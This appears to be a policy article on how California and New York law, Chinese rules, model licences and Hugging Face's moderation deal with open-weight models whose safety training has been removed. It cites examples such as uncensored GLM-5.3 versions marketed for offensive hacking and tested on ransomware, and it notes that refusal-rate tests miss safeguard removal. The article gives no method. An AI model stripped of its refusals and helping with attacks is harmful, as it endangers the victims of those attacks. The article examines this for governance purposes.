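California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of these risks when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must report serious incidents too, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

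SB 53 doesn't exempt open weights, and it counts letting others modify or copy a model as deploying it. But it requires disclosure and doesn't forbid release, so a company could publish the weights of a very capable model if it followed its own framework and was honest about the risks.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form outside AI models. A developer can therefore argue that the information is already in a textbook, but not that a rival's chatbot already provides it, which rules out one version of the replaceability argument.

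Someone who fine-tunes another company's model is almost never a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition depends on how much computing power that person used or intends to use. A person could therefore remove the safety training from one of the largest models in the world without having to file a report with California.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden them to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have blocked some open releases. However, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, which has no such ban.

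*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, encourages open-weight models and lets developers decide whether to release them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers have to follow the California and New York laws unless a court or Congress overrides them.

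### Chinese rules

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. These companies are responsible for what their services produce, and many must pass a security assessment. The rules do not cover organisations that develop models without offering such a service. A developer that only posts weights for download may therefore have fewer duties than a company that puts the same model in a chatbot.

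A national standard that took effect in November 2025 relies heavily on refusal rates. A service should refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should. A good refusal score doesn't show what someone could do with the weights after removing the safeguards. Z.ai and Concordia AI recommend malicious fine-tuning tests, but their framework is voluntary.

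Chinese courts can also punish people for what they do with an altered model. Courts in Zhejiang have convicted people of selling obscene AI images, but those convictions were for selling illegal material and don't establish that removing safeguards is a crime.

### What licences forbid

A licence sets the conditions on which a developer lets other people use a model. Some licences allow nearly everything, while others ban harmful uses or the removal of safeguards.

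| Licence | Example | Harmful uses | Removing refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | GLM-5.3 | No restriction | Allowed |
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss | No restriction | Allowed |
| Responsible AI licence | BLOOM, a model from 2022 | Bans a list of uses, and later versions must keep the ban | Not banned in itself |
| Gemma terms | Google's Gemma 3 | Bans many harmful uses | Bans attempts to get around safety filters |
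| Llama community licence | Meta's Llama 4 | Bans many harmful uses | Bans intentionally removing safety measures |

A permissive licence doesn't make a crime legal. Someone who uses GLM-5.3 for ransom attacks breaks the law even if they follow its MIT licence, whose main condition is that copies include the copyright notice. But under that licence, Z.ai can't object to someone removing the model's safety training and publishing the result.

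Meta's terms give it that right, but public examples of a developer enforcing such a term against a model stripped of its safety training are hard to find. Stripped versions of Llama and Gemma have circulated openly for years. Meta did send takedown requests to sites that shared the first LLaMA model after someone leaked it in 2023, but those requests concerned unauthorised distribution of weights it had not yet released to the public.

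Developers have reasons not to sue people who upload modified versions of their models. Many uploaders are anonymous, have little money and live abroad, and a lawsuit would advertise the modified model. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights at all, since a computer calculates them. If it doesn't, the developer may have to rely on contract law, which is harder to use against someone who got the file from someone else and never accepted the licence terms.

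A ban on removing safeguards can still be useful. Companies with legal departments tend to obey licences, and a hosting site can act on a developer's complaint without waiting for a court. The ban can also prohibit worthwhile research, so it should come with a simple way to get permission. Otherwise, a researcher who tests how easily a model's refusals can be removed may break the licence, even though the developer should have run the same test before release.

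### What Hugging Face bans and what it leaves up

Since few laws or licences stop anyone from publishing a model without its safety training, the decision often falls to the hosting site. Hugging Face bans content designed to damage systems or access them without permission, and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". According to *hugging face content policy* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, uploaders must also reduce the risk that their models could produce child abuse or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts, and ConductAtlas notes that the site reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories.

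Read literally, the ban on generating malicious code could cover almost any good programming model. It makes sense only if it applies to models built for that purpose. Stokel-Walker therefore asked where Hugging Face draws the line between an unrestricted tool and one meant for cyberattacks. The company didn't explain why it had removed one model advertised for attacks but left others online.

| Model | How its maker presented it | Designed for harm? | What happened |
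|---|---|---|---|
| First GLM-5.3 version | Without refusals, for offensive hacking | Probably, on the maker's own description | Removed in early October 2026 |
| Second GLM-5.3 version, same account | Without refusals, with no purpose in the name | Unclear | Still up in November, after users accept conditions |
| Kimi K3.1 version, same account | "Unrestricted" | Unclear | Still up in November |
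| Another maker's GLM-5.3 version | Built for offensive hacking, with ransomware among its successful tests | At least as clearly as the first | Still up in November |

The last model is the hardest to reconcile with the October takedown. If a label such as "offensive" was enough to remove the first model, Hugging Face should have removed this one too. If the label wasn't enough, because professional testers also do offensive work, Hugging Face must have had another reason to remove the first. It may have treated the two differently because it received a complaint about only one, but that wouldn't justify the difference.

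Labels are easy to change, so Hugging Face could also look at what the maker did. Training a model on attacks, or reporting tests on ransomware without mentioning permission or defence, is better evidence of a harmful purpose than removing the model's refusals. The site could then test whether the model gives better help with attacks than the original. These checks wouldn't settle every case, but they would be harder to evade than a search for words in a title.

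Purpose is easier to judge for models that make nude images of real people. AI Forensics found that Hugging Face hosted models specifically designed to do this from a photograph, without the person's consent. Such a model has few plausible uses that don't wrong somebody, whereas a model that writes attack code may help a hospital test its defences. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent central to the site's rules, so these models violate its principles as well as its bans.

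Hugging Face can block models that endanger the people who download them. In November 2026 it blocked five that contained hidden commands to start malware, according to Dobler (2026), in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*. Those cases are simpler than that of a model stripped of its safety training, which contains no such command and becomes dangerous only when somebody asks it for help with something harmful.

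### Whether hosts should do more

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting site can become liable for illegal content if it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. But a language model without its safety training is usually not illegal in itself, so a complaint about one may give the site no legal reason to remove it. The Act also requires sites to apply their own terms diligently and objectively. When a site such as Hugging Face takes down a model, it must tell the uploader why, but not necessarily a journalist.

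In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that about one in six of the women were depicted in, or associated with, sexual deepfakes. They argue that EU rules act too late, rely on victims to find and report the images, and put the strongest duties on the largest platforms although most of the harm is on small sites. They propose that hosts and payment companies should have to check for such abuse and be liable for failing to prevent it, and that the new ban should cover the misuse of open-weight models.

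Their evidence is about sexual images, so the same rules may not suit language models. The argument about timing also applies to language models, because versions of a new model without safety training can appear within hours, and a takedown doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Cybersecurity expert Woodward told Stokel-Walker that conversations may be needed with sites like Hugging Face about offering uncensored models to everyone. A few accounts supply most downloads of these models, so a host could affect much of the supply by dealing with a few dozen uploaders.

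The main argument against stricter rules is that uploaders would move elsewhere. Someone banned from Hugging Face can use a site in another country or share files directly, possibly with no moderation. Researchers would also find it harder to count and test the models. Some uploaders would certainly move, but the casual users who most depend on others to remove safety training may not follow them to an obscure site.

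Stricter rules could also take models away from defenders. Woodward himself reportedly accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate weaknesses. A host that faces heavy fines for leaving up a dangerous model, and none for removing a harmless one, will remove too many. Hugging Face had more than 2.9 million models in July 2026, and a host of that size would have to rely on automatic checks, which could mistake a novelist's model for a criminal's.

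Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* argues that open development spreads power and lets more people look for possible harms, but accepts that it leaves less control over risk. A host can also restrict access to a model instead of deleting it or leaving it open to everyone. Hugging Face already lets uploaders require people to accept conditions before downloading a model, though a criminal can accept them too. Checking identities would deter more people but would also reduce privacy somewhat.

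The strictest checks make most sense for versions of the most capable models that have had their safety training removed, because these add the most danger. A host could delay such a version for a few days while someone tests it, explain the decision to its maker, and allow an appeal. A small model for writing horror stories could go online at once. The host would need to update its list of capable models often and publish how it chose them, particularly now that Hugging Face belongs to Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in how many people run open models.
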